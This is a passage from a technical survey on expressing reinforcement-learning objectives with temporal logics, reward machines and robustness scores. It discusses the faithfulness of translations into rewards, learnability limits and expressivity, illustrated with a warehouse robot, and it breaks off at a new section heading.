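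Littman and colleagues found plain LTL "too unforgiving" for learning and shortened the horizon in another way. In their geometric LTL, each temporal operator has a fixed probability of expiring at every step. If that probability is 1%, "always" lasts for 100 steps on average. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) later proved that learning these objectives can come with the kind of guarantee that is impossible for plain LTL. However, the designer must also choose the expiry probability, which has an effect much like that of a discount factor.

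### What the words refer to

The truth values in a formula come from a labelling function, which takes a state and returns the propositions that are true in it. If it returns {person, in_walkway} for one moment in the warehouse, the formula is false, whatever else happens in the run. Jothimurugan and colleagues assume that every basic statement can be evaluated in every state, and they describe this as a common assumption in the field. In a simulator, a program can read everyone's position directly, but in a real warehouse it has to work out where people are from camera images.

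Suppose the engineers connect "person" to the camera's detector. The rule now means that the robot is never on the walkway while the camera detects a person there. If the camera misses a crouching worker and the robot drives at him, the run still satisfies the formula. The logic is correct, but "person" in the formula doesn't mean what was intended. This fault belongs to the translation gap if the manager's document defines a person as a human being, and to the writing gap if it defines a person as a detection.

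Other words can also be defined in more than one way. "In_walkway" could mean that one wheel is over the yellow line or that the whole robot is. "Delivered" could mean that the box is on the bench or that the robot has stopped beside it. In the boat race, "up" could mean entering the tile or being on it, and under the second meaning a boat that pauses on the tile for a step breaks the rule. A well-chosen definition can also capture part of the intention without a change to the formula. If "person" is true whenever the camera detects somebody or its image is too poor to tell, the robot treats the walkway as occupied when dust covers the lens.

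*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that labels are bound to be uncertain in practice. A self-driving car, for instance, has to use camera and laser data that may be noisy or obstructed to judge whether a pedestrian is crossing. The paper's running example is a mining robot that must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but cannot reliably tell gold from pyrite. At one cell that contains pyrite, the robot estimates a 60% chance of gold. If it counts anything above 50% as gold, it digs there, drives to the depot and treats the job as done.

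Even if the robot keeps track of the probability, it can become overconfident by treating each dig as independent evidence. Five digs in that same cell then raise its belief that it has gold to about 99% (1 − 0.4⁵), even though all five judgements share one mistake. Li, Chen and colleagues warn that ignoring such shared errors can lead to dangerous behaviour. A camera that does not recognise a crouching worker may miss the worker ten frames in a row, so ten frames without a detection are much weaker evidence of an empty walkway than ten independent looks.

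### Signal temporal logic and the degree of satisfaction

Many requirements concern quantities such as distance, speed and time. Maler and Ničković (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced a logic for them, now known as signal temporal logic (STL). Its basic statements compare a quantity with a threshold, and its operators can carry time intervals, so that F[0,30] means "at some point in the next 30 seconds". In a later paper, Maler and Ničković give the example of a signal x that must always stay below 6 in size. After a trigger, it must also fall below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300:

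G(|x| < 6) ∧ G(trigger → F[0,600] G[0,300] |x| < 1)

STL formulas are true or false like those of LTL, but they also have a numerical degree of satisfaction, which the literature usually calls robustness. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) set out the standard rules in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification*:

- The statement x > c scores x − c, and x < c scores c − x.
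- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher.
- G takes the lowest score over its time interval, and F takes the highest.
- For φ U ψ, take each moment in the interval and find the lower of ψ's score at that moment and φ's worst score before it. The result is the highest of these values.

A positive score means the formula is true and a negative score means it is false. Zhang and colleagues use the score for testing, where engineers search for inputs that make a system break a requirement. If the speed must stay below 120, a run that peaks at 60 and a run that peaks at 115 both pass, but the second gets a lower score because it came closer to failing, and the search can use that difference. Li, Vasile and Belta use the score as a reward.

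Suppose the robot must always keep more than 1 metre from people and must at some point come within 0.5 metres of its goal:

G(clearance > 1) ∧ F(distance < 0.5)

A run with five recorded moments might look like this, in metres:

| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance | 3 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Clearance − 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | **0.2** | 1 |
| Distance to goal | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.1 |
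| 0.5 − distance | −7.5 | −5.5 | −3.5 | −1.5 | **0.4** |

The score for "always" is the worst clearance margin, 0.2, and the score for "eventually" is the best arrival margin, 0.4. The conjunction's score is the lower of the two, so the run scores 0.2.

The fourth moment alone determines that score. If the robot kept 10 metres away from everyone at the other four moments and stopped exactly on its goal, the run would still score 0.2. It would also score 0.2 if the robot passed people at 1.2 metres the whole way, which the people would surely like less. Leaving more room at the fourth moment would raise the score only to 0.4, because the third moment and the arrival each limit it to that.

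The score also adds preferences that the formula does not contain. Li, Ma and Belta give the example of a position that must lie between 5 and 10 at some point. For a run through 11, 6 and 7, the positions score −1, 1 and 2, so the run scores 2. Position 7 scores higher than position 6 because it is nearer the middle of the range, although both satisfy the formula.

### Units that act like weights

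Taking the lower of two margins makes sense only if the margins are comparable. Suppose an engineer records clearance in centimetres but leaves the distance to the goal in metres. The clearance margin is then 20 and the arrival margin is 0.4, so the run scores 0.4. In a second run, the robot passes somebody at 1.1 metres but stops 5 centimetres closer to the goal. With both margins in metres, the second run scores 0.1 and ranks below the first, which scores 0.2. With clearance in centimetres, the second run scores 0.45 and ranks above the first. Changing the units cannot turn a failed run into a successful one, because the signs stay the same, but it can change which of two successful runs ranks higher. It therefore brings back some of the arbitrariness that Li, Ma and Belta criticised in weights.

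Zhang and colleagues call this the scale problem and illustrate it with a car whose speed must exceed 20 whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute. The engine margin can run into thousands while the speed margin stays in the tens, so one can hide the other completely. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour widens the gap. Replacing the minimum and maximum with multiplication and addition does not solve the problem, and they doubt that any fixed set of operations would. Their own search method works on one part of the formula at a time and learns which part is more promising, which avoids combining the scores.

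*Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives a case where the combined score misleads the tester. The requirement is that the speed stays below 50 for 10 seconds or the engine exceeds 2,700 revolutions within 30 seconds. In one run, the speed never passes 5 and the engine never passes 1,000. The two parts score 45 and −1,700, and "or" takes the higher score, 45. Compared with engine margins in the thousands, 45 looks as if the run barely met the requirement, yet the car would have to go ten times as fast to break the speed limit. The paper proposes attaching to each score the range of the quantity that produced it. Speed margins here run from −70 to 50, so 45 is close to the best possible.

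However, someone has to choose the ranges, and the scores depend on that choice. If the warehouse engineers divided each clearance margin by the largest one possible, the robot's 0.2-metre margin would score about 0.011 in a hall where people can be at most 20 metres away and about 0.005 in one where they can be at most 40 metres away, even though the robot would pass the worker at 1.2 metres in both.

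## How is a learning system trained on a formula?

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) lists the four steps most methods use to turn a formula into rewards and train on them. A program translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the labels of each state and records how far the run has progressed. The program runs the automaton alongside the environment, so the agent's state includes this record. It then attaches rewards to the automaton's moves and passes the result to an ordinary learning algorithm.

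### The automaton and the product

The warehouse rule, F delivered ∧ G ¬(person ∧ in_walkway), needs an automaton with three states:

| State | What has happened so far | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| waiting | no delivery and no violation | "broken" if the robot and a person are both on the walkway; otherwise "done" if the box is delivered |
| done | a delivery and no violation | "broken" if the robot and a person are both on the walkway |
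| broken | a violation | always "broken" |

A run satisfies the rule if the automaton reaches "done" and never leaves it. Automata for endless runs usually express this as a Büchi condition, under which a run satisfies the formula if it passes infinitely often through states or transitions marked as accepting. Here "done" is the only accepting state.

The combination of environment and automaton is called the product. Each of its states pairs a state of the environment with a state of the automaton, such as (edge of the walkway, waiting). This lets rewards handle objectives about order. The automaton for "stay off the walkway until you have looked" has one state for before the robot has looked and another for after. The same spot on the floor therefore appears in the product more than once, and the robot can learn to stop there if it has not looked and drive on if it has. The automaton has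 to keep running after training, because the learned policy depends on its state.

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, write out the training loop for a standard algorithm called Q-learning. The program keeps an estimate Q of future reward for every environment state s, automaton state q and action a. After each step, the automaton reads the labels and moves, and the program adjusts the estimate:

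Q(s, q, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, q, a) + α · [ R + Γ · max Q(s′, q′, a′) ]

R is the reward, Γ is the discount factor, and the last term is the highest estimate for any action in the next combined state. The step size α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The update does not require the transition probabilities.

Some formulas also require the agent to guess about the future. With F G up, it must guess when the pendulum is up for good, because it cannot tell from the run so far whether the pendulum will fall again. A common solution is a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which gives the agent an extra action for guessing that the pendulum will stay up from now on. This action changes the automaton's state but does not affect the pendulum. If the pendulum then falls, the agent cannot take the guess back, but in the next episode it can wait longer before guessing.

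### Reward machines

A reward machine, introduced by Toro Icarte and colleagues in 2018, is like an automaton but produces numerical rewards instead of accepting or rejecting. It has a finite set of states, a starting state, a rule for moving between states as events occur, and a reward function for each state. An ordinary reward function is a reward machine with a single state. Designers can write a reward machine by hand or derive one from an automaton, for instance by giving a reward of 1 when the warehouse automaton first enters "done".

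In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation*, Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) give an example that requires this memory. A car should visit a petrol station exactly once, and it is trained to maximise its average reward per step over an endless run. A reward machine with three states can track whether the car has visited never, once or more than once, and give a reward of 1 at each step while the count is one. No reward function without memory works, because a car that visits exactly once behaves like a car that never visits on all but a few steps, so both get the same average reward.

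### When the rewards rank the wrong policy first

Suppose the formula is just F delivered, and the robot earns a reward of 1 when it first delivers the box. One policy delivers at step 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise never. Another always delivers, but not until step 20. By the formula, the slow policy is better, because it succeeds with certainty. The discounted returns are:

| Discount factor γ | Quick policy, 0.9γ² | Slow policy, γ²⁰ |
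|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.882 | 0.818 |
| 0.999 | 0.898 | 0.980 |

With γ = 0.99, training favours the quick policy, which fails one time in ten, over the slow, reliable one. The ranking is correct once γ exceeds about 0.9942. But if the slow policy needs 200 steps, even 0.999 is too low, because the slow policy then scores only 0.819. The safe value of γ depends on how long the slow policy takes and how often the quick one fails, and a learner usually starts without either figure.

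Discounting also changed which policy was best when the designer wrote the rewards directly, but the discount was then part of the stated objective. When the rewards are translated from a formula, the formula already defines which policy is better, so a different ranking is an error in the translation.

A faithful translation avoids such faults. It uses the formula and the environment's states, actions and labels to produce rewards. Any policy that is best under those rewards is also best for the formula, whatever the transition probabilities are. Alur and colleagues proved that no translation to discounted rewards is faithful, even for a formula as simple as "reach the goal".

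In the proof, the environment is chosen after the designer has fixed the rewards and the discount. Suppose a robot faces two doors. Door A leads straight to the goal and door B leads to a closed room, so rewards that fit the formula must give door A the higher return by some margin. Because of the discount, all rewards after some step t add up to less than half of that margin. The building is then changed slightly. Door A now very occasionally jams for good, and the room behind door B has an exit that opens at random. The robot eventually gets out and reaches the goal, but the exit opens so rarely that the robot is almost certainly still inside at step t. These changes hardly affect the returns, so door A still has the higher one, even though only door B leads to the goal with certainty. The proof holds however much memory the rewards depend on, so it also rules out every discounted reward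 machine.

Average reward works better. If the robot gets a reward of 1 at every step after it reaches the goal, a finite delay doesn't change the average over an endless run. The quick and slow policies then score 0.9 and 1, their probabilities of satisfying the formula. For a safety formula, the reward is 1 per step until the first violation and 0 afterwards. Alur and colleagues proved that both translations are faithful. The warehouse rule combines the two kinds of formula, and a reward of 1 per step while its automaton is in "done" works for the same reason.

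### Goals that must recur

Average reward causes another problem when a formula requires something to happen repeatedly. The formula G F at_dock requires the robot to return to its dock infinitely often, no matter how frequently, but the average reward for being at the dock depends on frequency. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares a policy that always makes an accepting transition every ten steps with one that has a 50% chance of making an accepting transition at every step and otherwise fails altogether. The first policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 but averages a reward of 0.1 per step, while the second satisfies it with probability 0.5 but averages 0.5.

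Hahn and colleagues used this flaw and another one to refute a 2014 method by Sadigh and colleagues, which derived rewards from a Rabin automaton. Such an automaton defines acceptance by pairs of sets of transitions. In each pair, the transitions in one set must eventually stop, and the other set must keep recurring. The method takes one pair at a time, penalising transitions in the first set and rewarding those in the second. Sadigh and colleagues claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, the best policy for these rewards also does, given a suitable pair, a high enough discount factor and a large enough penalty.

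The counterexample is a grid of four cells. The robot starts in the top left and can rest or go. "Go" moves it along its row with probability p and along its column otherwise. The formula requires it to settle for good in either the top-right or the bottom-left cell and never enter the bottom-right one. It can always do this by going once and then resting. But the two permitted cells belong to different Rabin pairs. If the rewards are only for the top-right cell, a robot that lands in the bottom left has to move on, and may enter the forbidden cell. Its best chance of success from the start is then 1/(2 − p). If the rewards are only for the bottom-left cell, the best chance is 1/(1 + p). When p is one half, both chances are two thirds, so the trained robot fails in a third of its runs.

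The repair uses a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which has no transitions to penalise, and adds an exit. Each time the automaton makes an accepting transition, the run moves to the exit with a small probability 1 − ζ, and only reaching the exit gives a reward. A run that makes infinitely many accepting transitions reaches the exit with probability 1, however far apart those transitions are. A run that makes only ten reaches it with probability 1 − ζ¹⁰, which is about 10% for ζ = 0.99 and 1% for ζ = 0.999.

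Hahn and colleagues proved that above some threshold for ζ, every policy that is best for reaching the exit is also best for satisfying the formula. The threshold depends on how many accepting transitions a policy may make before it settles into success or failure, and on the gap between the best policy and the next best. Both depend on the unknown transition probabilities. The researchers tested the method on 21 small models with 3 to 122 states, and a separate program with full access to each model confirmed the satisfaction probabilities the learner found.

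One of these models shows why ζ matters in practice. The agent chooses once between two paths. One has accepting transitions all along it but ends in failure, and the other has none until it ends in success. In theory any ζ works, because the formula can be satisfied with certainty. But when trained for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps with a low ζ, the learner rated the paths as equally good and chose at random, so it succeeded half the time. It chose correctly only when ζ was close to 1.

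A high ζ delays the reward. With ζ = 0.999, a successful run makes 1,000 accepting transitions on average before it receives any reward. In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020), Hahn and colleagues acknowledge that this long delay means training needs long episodes. Bozkurt and colleagues add that Q-learning without a discount can get stuck. For example, if every estimate starts at 1, no update will lower it.

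Bozkurt and colleagues use two discount factors instead. An accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ_B and discounts later rewards by γ_B. Every other state gives no reward and discounts by γ, which is much closer to 1, so time between accepting states reduces the return only slightly. A run that stays in accepting states forever has a return of (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1. As both factors approach 1, with γ approaching faster, the return of each policy approaches its probability of satisfying the formula. As before, how close the factors need to be to 1 depends on the environment.

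Alur and colleagues had left open whether any translation to average rewards is faithful for all of LTL. They had shown only that a reward machine that reads just the labels cannot be faithful for a formula such as G F at_dock. Le and colleagues found a translation that is faithful for all of LTL. Their machine also takes the states and actions as input, and it keeps a list of every transition that has occurred. From this list it computes loops in which the robot could satisfy the formula forever, and it fixes one action for each state in a loop. The robot receives a reward of 1 per step as long as it takes those actions. If it takes a different action, it receives no reward until it discovers a new transition. Every step in the loop gives the same reward, so how often the robot returns to the dock no longer matters. If a loop has a way out that is missing from the list, the robot will almost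 surely find it eventually.

This translation also tolerates imperfect training, because a policy whose average reward is close to the best possible has a satisfaction probability at least as close to the best possible. But the machine can be very large, because the number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of transitions. If the engineers know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities, a machine about as large as the automaton is enough. To train on the average reward, Le and colleagues solve a series of discounted problems, with a discount factor of 1 − 1/k and an error tolerance of 1/k in round k. They proved that from some round onwards every policy this produces is optimal, but they did not show which round that is.

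### How much experience is enough?

For most formulas, nobody can work out the round in advance, because only finite-horizon formulas allow the guarantee of near-optimal learning that Yang and colleagues studied. Under this guarantee, the learned policy is probably close to the best one after a number of samples that depends on the required accuracy and the size of the environment, but not on the environment's transition probabilities.

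The proof centers on a pair of environments that look alike. For example, a robot might face a closed door with two unmarked buttons. In one building, each press of the left button opens the door with probability p, and each press of the right button locks it forever with probability p. Otherwise, a press does nothing. In the other building, the buttons are swapped. The formula is "eventually the door opens", and in either building, pressing the correct button until the door opens satisfies it with probability 1.

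Until the door has opened or locked at least once in training, the robot's experience is the same in both buildings. The chance of seeing either event in N presses is at most

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a million and N is 10,000, this is about 1%. In the other 99% of cases the learner can only guess. Any policy's chances of opening the door in the two buildings add up to 1, so no policy can be close to the best in both. To be right with 90% confidence, the learner needs at least log(0.2)/log(1 − p) presses, or about 1.6 million for this p. If p is a thousand times smaller, it needs about a thousand times as many. Since the learner does not know p, no number of presses fixed in advance is enough for every p.

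Yang and colleagues extend this to every formula without a finite horizon. Each such formula has a pattern of events that would satisfy it if repeated forever, but from which the run can still fail at any time, or a pattern that would violate it if repeated forever, but from which the run can still succeed. They design the two buildings around that possible change in outcome. For finite-horizon formulas, they convert the task into rewards over a fixed number of steps, for which learning algorithms with guarantees already exist.

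Alur and colleagues independently proved the impossibility for safety formulas. Suppose that one way of waiting is perfectly safe and another breaks the rule once in a million steps. Ten thousand trials of each will probably look identical, but over an endless run the second is certain to break the rule. A tiny error in the learner's model of the environment can therefore turn the best policy into the worst.

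Discounted rewards do come with the guarantee, but only because they make the difference between the buttons unimportant. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for opening the door and p at one in a million, pressing the correct button forever has an expected return of about 0.0001. Pressing the wrong one earns 0, which is so close to the best return that a system can meet the guarantee without ever opening the door.

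Yang and colleagues also ran the methods of Sadigh, Hahn, Bozkurt and their colleagues on the button problem, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell. The theorem concerns the worst case, so a learner may still do well in a warehouse where everything that matters happens daily. The theorem is more worrying for safety rules, because the events that break them are often rare.

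There are several ways around the theorem, and each gives something up:

- **Set a deadline.** The 200-step version of the warehouse rule has a finite horizon, and special-purpose languages keep such formulas short. But a delivery at step 201 then counts as a failure, and violations after the deadline do not count at all.
- **Find out more about the environment.** Brázdil and colleagues (2014) require the smallest transition probability as an input, and Fu and Topcu (2014) the time that the system takes to settle down. If p is known to be at least 0.01, the minimum for the button problem falls from 1.6 million presses to about 160. If that figure is wrong, the guarantee no longer applies.
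- **Accept whatever accuracy the time allows.** An algorithm by Ashok and colleagues (2019) stops when its time is up and returns a policy with a bound on how far it may fall short. The bound can be 1, which rules nothing out.
- **Train on something close to the formula.** Discounted methods and the exit method do this at any fixed setting, and so does the geometric logic of Littman and colleagues. The best policy for the substitute may not be the best for the formula.
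- **Learn in the limit.** The method of Le and colleagues keeps the original formula but gives no date by which the policy will be good.

### Rewards for partial progress

Even a faithful translation is of little use if the agent almost never earns the reward. Shao says methods with optimality guarantees are impractical because it is unclear how to set their key parameters and they need too much experience. One remedy is to keep the rewards unchanged but learn more from each step. Because the program has the automaton's rules, it can compute what each real step would have earned from every other automaton state. Shao uses this technique, which he calls counterfactual imagining, in a provably optimal learner that needs less experience than earlier methods.

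Another remedy, proposed by Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024) in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, is to measure how far each automaton state is from acceptance and reward the agent whenever that distance shrinks. They also show how this can go wrong. In a small grid, a robot has 25 steps to collect an orange flag and a blue flag without touching a yellow one. One policy reaches a blue flag in 10 steps but then runs out of time. Another completes the task by collecting the orange flag at step 16 and a blue flag at step 20. If each flag is worth 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the failing policy scores higher than the successful one, 0.39 to 0.34.

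Adding a penalty for every step without progress made this worse. The scores became −1.15 and −1.33, while a policy that walked straight into the yellow flag, ending the episode after 5 steps, scored −0.69. These rewards and penalties replace a reward for finishing, rather than being added to one by the rule of Ng, Harada and Russell, which would have left the ranking unchanged.

Kwon and colleagues therefore adjust the distances during training. If too few episodes succeed, they increase the distance of every state that is no closer to acceptance than the current policy gets. In the flag example, one adjustment raises the distance when the agent has one flag from 1 to 101. If the agent is again rewarded for reducing the distance, completing the task scores about 13.9, while stopping at one flag still scores 0.39. In their tests, the adaptive rewards generally produced better policies sooner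 than existing reward-machine methods did.

Signal temporal logic can give partial credit in a different way, by scoring how strongly a run satisfies or violates the formula. Li, Vasile and Belta used such a score as the reward, but their method can compute it only after the run ends, so it gives no guidance during the run. Averaging the score also changes the objective. The earlier requirement was that the robot keep more than 1 metre from people and come within 0.5 metres of its goal. A careful policy scores 0.2 on every run, so it always meets the requirement. A bolder policy scores 0.4 on nine runs out of ten, but on the tenth it passes somebody at half a metre and scores −0.5. Its average is 0.31, so training favours it even though it breaks the requirement in a tenth of its runs.

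Quantitative reward monitors measure how well a formula is satisfied at every step. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) builds them from formulas over finite runs whose basic statements have values between 0 and 1. For a pole balanced on a cart, "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 as it tilts to the limit. The monitor stores the lowest value so far for "always" and the highest so far for "eventually", and gives the formula's current value as the reward at each step. If the agent violates a safety formula, the monitor cancels all further rewards, including those from other formulas. The number of states and transitions in a monitor grows only in proportion to the length of the formula.

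Adalat and Belardinelli compared these monitors with Boolean ones, which pay only for complete satisfaction, and with the reward functions that came with 12 standard test environments. They scored each episode with a measure of task completion that the agent could not see. These are some of the averages over training:

| Environment | Original reward | Boolean monitor | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
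| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Bipedal Walker | 16.8% | 7.4% | 14.4% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |
| Frozen Lake (cross a grid with holes) | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |

The quantitative monitor beat the Boolean one in 11 of the 12 environments, by 0.4 to 90 percentage points. The exception was Frozen Lake. Adalat and Belardinelli note that in small grids a distance measure can mislead the agent because it ignores obstacles. The original reward was still the best of the three in nine environments, in some cases because it used information the monitors did not have.

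The comparison may make the quantitative monitors look better than they are, because the measure of completion in the cart-and-pole task is the average of the same two quantities that the quantitative monitor rewards. The designers also gave the formula for reaching the goal a weight of 2 and the formula for staying balanced a weight of 4, so this method still needs the hand-chosen weights that formulas were supposed to replace.

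The translation is also not faithful to the formula. Adalat and Belardinelli proved that the monitor computes the formula's value correctly at each step, but training maximises the sum of those values. Suppose the formula is "eventually reach the goal", and the value of the basic statement is the fraction of the way the robot has covered. Without discounting, a robot that immediately covers 60% of the way and then stands still for 100 steps collects 60. A robot that waits 50 steps for the walkway to clear and then goes straight to the goal collects only about 50 in the same time.

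## What can each way of writing objectives express?

Rewards and logical formulas can express different objectives, so choosing one limits what a designer can specify. Alur and colleagues proved that no translation into discounted rewards faithfully captures even the objective "reach the goal". Some other objectives can be written as rewards but not as formulas.

The boldest claim for rewards is Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis, which says that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal the agent receives. Murphy remarks in *Reinforcement Learning* that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes.

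If a goal is just one policy that should come out best, a reward function can easily express it. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that some reward function makes any given deterministic policy optimal, as long as the policy chooses its actions from the present state alone. For instance, the designer can give a reward of 1 only when the agent does what that policy would do. But a designer who can write that reward function already knows the right action in every state. Training also rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so Skalse and Abate set a stricter test, in which the reward must rank all policies correctly, including the mediocre ones at which training may stop.

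### One shelf on each side

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. For each kind, they found examples that no Markov reward can express.

One example has the structure of an "exclusive or", meaning one or the other but not both. Suppose the warehouse robot also checks stock. On each round it passes point A and then point B, and at each point it can scan the shelf on its left or the shelf on its right. The manager wants one scan of each side per round, in either order. Write L_A for the reward for scanning left at A, and so on. Leaving out a discount common to all four, the returns for one round are:

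| Policy | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| left, then right | yes | L_A + γR_B |
| right, then left | yes | R_A + γL_B |
| left both times | no | L_A + γL_B |
| right both times | no | R_A + γR_B |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to L_A + R_A + γ(L_B + R_B), and so do those of the two unacceptable ones. The designer therefore cannot pick numbers that give both acceptable policies higher returns than both unacceptable ones.

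A little memory solves this problem. If the state records which side the robot scanned at A, the designer can reward scanning the other side at B. A reward machine can keep that record, and a temporal logic formula can list the two acceptable patterns. But a reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it cannot count without limit. For example, it could not check that the robot brings back exactly as many empty crates as it took out if that number could be arbitrarily large. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) extends reward machines with a richer monitoring language so that rewards can depend on such counts.

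Abel and colleagues also tested how common the problem is. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of some small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching Markov reward, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies were less alike. Given a complete model of the environment, their algorithm either builds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. However, they proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single function that works in all of them. A company with several warehouses might therefore need a different reward function for each, even if it wants the same behaviour everywhere.

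### Seventeen formalisms

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 formalisms, or ways of stating an objective. It counts one formalism as able to express another if, in every finite environment, the first can produce every ranking of policies that the second can. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, it proves whether the first can express the second. To prove that it cannot, one needs only a single ranking in a single environment that the second can produce and the first cannot.

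The table gives five such rankings for four of the formalisms. The discounted and average rewards in it are Markov rewards, without added memory.

| Ranking of policies | Discounted reward | Reward machine | Average reward | LTL formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scan of each side, in either order | yes with memory only | yes | yes with memory only | yes |
| Three fixed routes, from best to worst | yes | yes | yes | no |
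| No risk above any risk, and all risks equal | no | no | yes | yes |
| Careful start above careless start, same ending | yes | yes | no | yes |
| At least 50% success, with no credit for more | no | no | no | no |

Suppose the robot can pass a worker at three metres, at one metre or close enough to touch, and there is no randomness. Each route then produces a single trajectory, for which a formula is either true (1) or false (0), so at least two of the three routes must tie. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 can rank all three. When outcomes are random, formulas can distinguish more routes, because the probability of satisfying a formula can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The numerical score of signal temporal logic could also separate the routes, but Subramani and colleagues leave it out of the comparison.

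**Ranking zero risk above any risk.** Suppose the robot waits beside the walkway, and at each step it rolls on with probability α and stays there. The formula "never on the walkway" is satisfied with probability 1 if α is zero and probability 0 otherwise, because with any positive α the robot is certain to enter the walkway at some point in an endless run. Discounted returns cannot change this abruptly. With a reward of 1 for each step off the walkway and γ = 0.99, raising α from zero to one in a million lowers the return by only about 0.01%. Reward machines have the same limit, since a tiny change in α barely affects the early steps and discounting gives the late ones almost no weight. The manager may well prefer the reward here, because under the formula a one-in-a-million chance per step is as bad as an even chance.

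If a robot eventually parks in its dock for good, its average reward is the same whether it first waits for a pedestrian or cuts in front of her, because the endless parked steps determine the average. The average-reward translations of Alur and colleagues avoid this problem by using an automaton as memory.

Methods that score each trajectory and then average, including satisfaction probability, cannot rank all policies that succeed at least 50% of the time equally and all others below them. Suppose a success scores a, a failure scores b, and a policy succeeds with probability p. Its expected score is b + p(a − b). Policies that succeed 50% and 90% of the time score the same only if a equals b, and then a policy that succeeds 40% of the time also scores the same. The designer has to apply the threshold after averaging, as a limit on expected cost does.

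No practical formalism can express every objective that the others can. Some abstract formalisms can express nearly every objective, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no algorithm can optimise them in general. One of these applies an arbitrary function to several expected returns. To cover its full range, their construction uses a separate reward function for every possible transition, which means 40,000 reward functions for 100 states and 4 actions. A complete ranking of the policies is the most expressive formalism, but nobody could write one down for a real robot.

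The comparison covers only stationary policies, which choose actions from the present state alone. This is a serious restriction for objectives about the order of events, unless the state includes the relevant history. Subramani and colleagues point out that all their negative results still hold when policies can use history, but some of the positive results do not. They also leave largely open how hard it is to train a system with each formalism, which an engineer would need to know before choosing one.

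### Priorities, gambles and fire exits

Skalse and Abate examined three families of task that people might want, the first of which involves several objectives. They proved that if a single Markov reward can rank policies correctly for such a task, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards can too. "Safety first, then speed" is not a weighted sum. Suppose the manager sets a penalty of 1,000 for a collision and 1 for a late delivery. Compared with a policy that always delivers on time, one that always delivers late but lowers the chance of a collision by one in a million gains 0.001 and loses 1. It therefore ranks lower, although strict priority for safety would rank it higher. With a larger collision penalty, the same problem arises at a smaller reduction in risk. Apart from degenerate cases, the theorem also rules out a single Markov reward for maximising the worst of several scores or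 for meeting as many thresholds as possible.

Caution about gambles is also hard to express with rewards. Many people would take a guaranteed 5 over a coin toss between 11 and 0, even though the toss averages 5.5. Economists describe this caution with a utility curve that flattens, so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Skalse and Abate proved that if γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can apply such a curve to the return of every conceivable trajectory. The designer can only rescale the return and add a constant.

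A simple case adapted from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows why memory matters here. An agent receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses 0 or 1. Its objective is the average total minus k times the variance of the total, where the total is the sum of the two numbers. If it always chooses 1, the total is 1 or 2, so the average is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of what it received, the total is always 1 and the variance is zero. Choosing the opposite is better when k exceeds 2, but an agent whose state omits the first number cannot do this.

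The third family, which Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, concerns what could happen. Their example is the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state", which a robot can satisfy without ever returning. Similarly, a fire exit must be kept clear so that people can leave, even if nobody does. Ordinary rewards and LTL formulas cover only what actually happens. Other logics, such as computation tree logic, can describe possible futures.

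For one particular floor, an engineer can list every position that blocks the exit and penalise each one. Skalse and Abate proved that any modal task has an equivalent reward in any single environment, but that no one reward works in all environments unless the modal part makes no real difference. They argue that this defeats much of the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is supposed to work in environments the designer does not know in detail. Modal instructions could also help when a danger is greater in reality than in the simulator, because a robot that avoids places where an accident could easily happen has more margin for error than one that avoids only the accidents.

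Researchers have built special algorithms for some tasks in each of the three families, so a task that no Markov reward can express may still be learnable.

### Which axiom does the task break?

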